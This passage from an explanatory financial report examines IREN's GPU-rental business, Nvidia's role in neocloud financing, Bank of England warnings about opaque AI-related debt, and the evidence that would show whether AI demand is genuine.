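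Nvidia's other two points are better supported in IREN's case. Nvidia has lent IREN nothing, and all of IREN's $200 million in AI revenue from July to September came from other customers. Daniel Roberts argues that the shortage is in supply. He told investors in May that all of IREN's operating capacity was under contract and that the company was "racing to build supply fast enough" to meet demand, according to MarketBeat (2026). Those contracts show that customers have agreed to pay, but the GPUs may still be idle part of the time.

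### Official warnings and how losses could spread

The Bank of England has given the most prominent official support to the critics' concern. In December 2025 it warned that losses on lending could threaten financial stability if AI share prices fell, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. By 26 November 2026 it was also concerned about the form of the financing, which its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The report warns that stress in one area has become more likely to spread to another.

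The Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. That would be about 8% of all bonds from financially strong companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also estimated these companies' potential exposure at slightly over $4 trillion, EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports. This total adds leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans to existing debt. Bond totals alone would leave out obligations such as Microsoft's $9.7 billion contract with IREN.

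IREN and Nvidia also haven't disclosed some terms of their deal. Without those terms, especially the ones on ending it early, a lender to another neocloud can't judge how much of IREN's business would survive a downturn.

If an AI developer renting GPUs at Mackenzie ran out of money, IREN would lose the rent but still owe the funds that financed the hardware. If it couldn't find another customer, those funds might take the GPUs and sell them cheaply. Other neoclouds would then face lower rents and their collateral would lose value, so their lenders might refuse new loans. Nvidia would lose orders just as used Nvidia GPUs came onto the market.

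Investors already link these companies closely, as share prices in late November showed. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, after President Trump had urged it to (Peck, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Neocloud shares and CoreWeave's bonds jumped on the news. The next day IREN fell 15% to $12.46, CoreWeave 14% and Nebius 13% (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 15%, CoreWeave Tumbles 14% as Neocloud Stocks Backtrack Monday's Rally*). IREN fell the most although it had the least debt of the three, which suggests that investors were selling neoclouds as a group.

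Nvidia's direct losses were small compared with its profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. At those prices, it had lost about $1.0 billion on the CoreWeave shares it bought in January and $0.2 billion on its investment in Nebius. The Bank of England also found that "spillovers across markets have been limited" since July. So far, the companies' share prices have fallen together, but there is much less evidence that losses have spread through the loans between them.

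### What evidence could settle the dispute

The two sides expect different things to happen as the first large contracts mature.

| Evidence | If the critics are right | If Nvidia is right |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from customers without Nvidia's money | A small or shrinking part of revenue | Most of revenue |
| Rents for older GPUs | Fall quickly as more halls open | Fall slowly or hold steady |
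| Renewals | Customers leave or demand large price cuts | Most customers stay |
| Defaults | Rise when new funding becomes scarce | Stay rare |

IREN's revenue favors Nvidia's view. The strongest evidence is customers' advance payments. Ehsan says one new customer is prepaying about 90% of the cost of its chips, and a company has little reason to pay that much early unless it expects to use them. But IREN hasn't named that customer, so outsiders can't check whether Nvidia or another supplier helped to fund it. They would also need to know whether AI developers' own users pay enough to cover the rent.

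Rental prices also favored Nvidia in late 2026, most clearly the doubled rents on IREN's old H100s. In September, Duprey (2026) argued in *IREN’s AI Pricing Is Exploding* that customers would pay far more than the prices in IREN's existing contracts. IREN was negotiating at about $25 million a year per megawatt of IT load in August, according to The Energy Mag, and its latest five-year contract pays about $22 million. The lower price isn't good evidence of a decline, because that contract includes the 90% prepayment.

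However, high rents can't show where the customers' money came from. Rents would also be high in a boom funded by investors, until the funding stopped. A better test would be whether H100 rents stay high after several months in which AI companies struggle to raise money.

The renewals at doubled prices are encouraging but cover very few GPUs. IREN had 816 H100s at first, equal to about 0.5% of the 150,000 GPUs in its 2026 plan. Most of its three-year contracts from 2026 will come up for renewal in 2029, and its contracts with Microsoft and Nvidia will not come up until 2031 or 2032. By then the GPUs will be several generations old, and neither company will be obliged to renew.

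IREN's AI revenue nearly tripled in a quarter, so it is unlikely that many of its customers had stopped paying. But defaults usually come some time after a downturn begins. IREN's mining subsidiaries defaulted on their loans about a year after Bitcoin's price peaked in November 2021. If AI companies follow a similar timetable, the autumn 2026 fall in AI shares may not lead to many defaults until late 2027. Some analysts warned in October that most neoclouds would not survive the decade (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 6%, Then Recovers After Co-CEO's No-Debt Reassurance*). Roberts acknowledged in November that investors had begun to ask of each contract "whether it can be delivered, financed and run at a profit".
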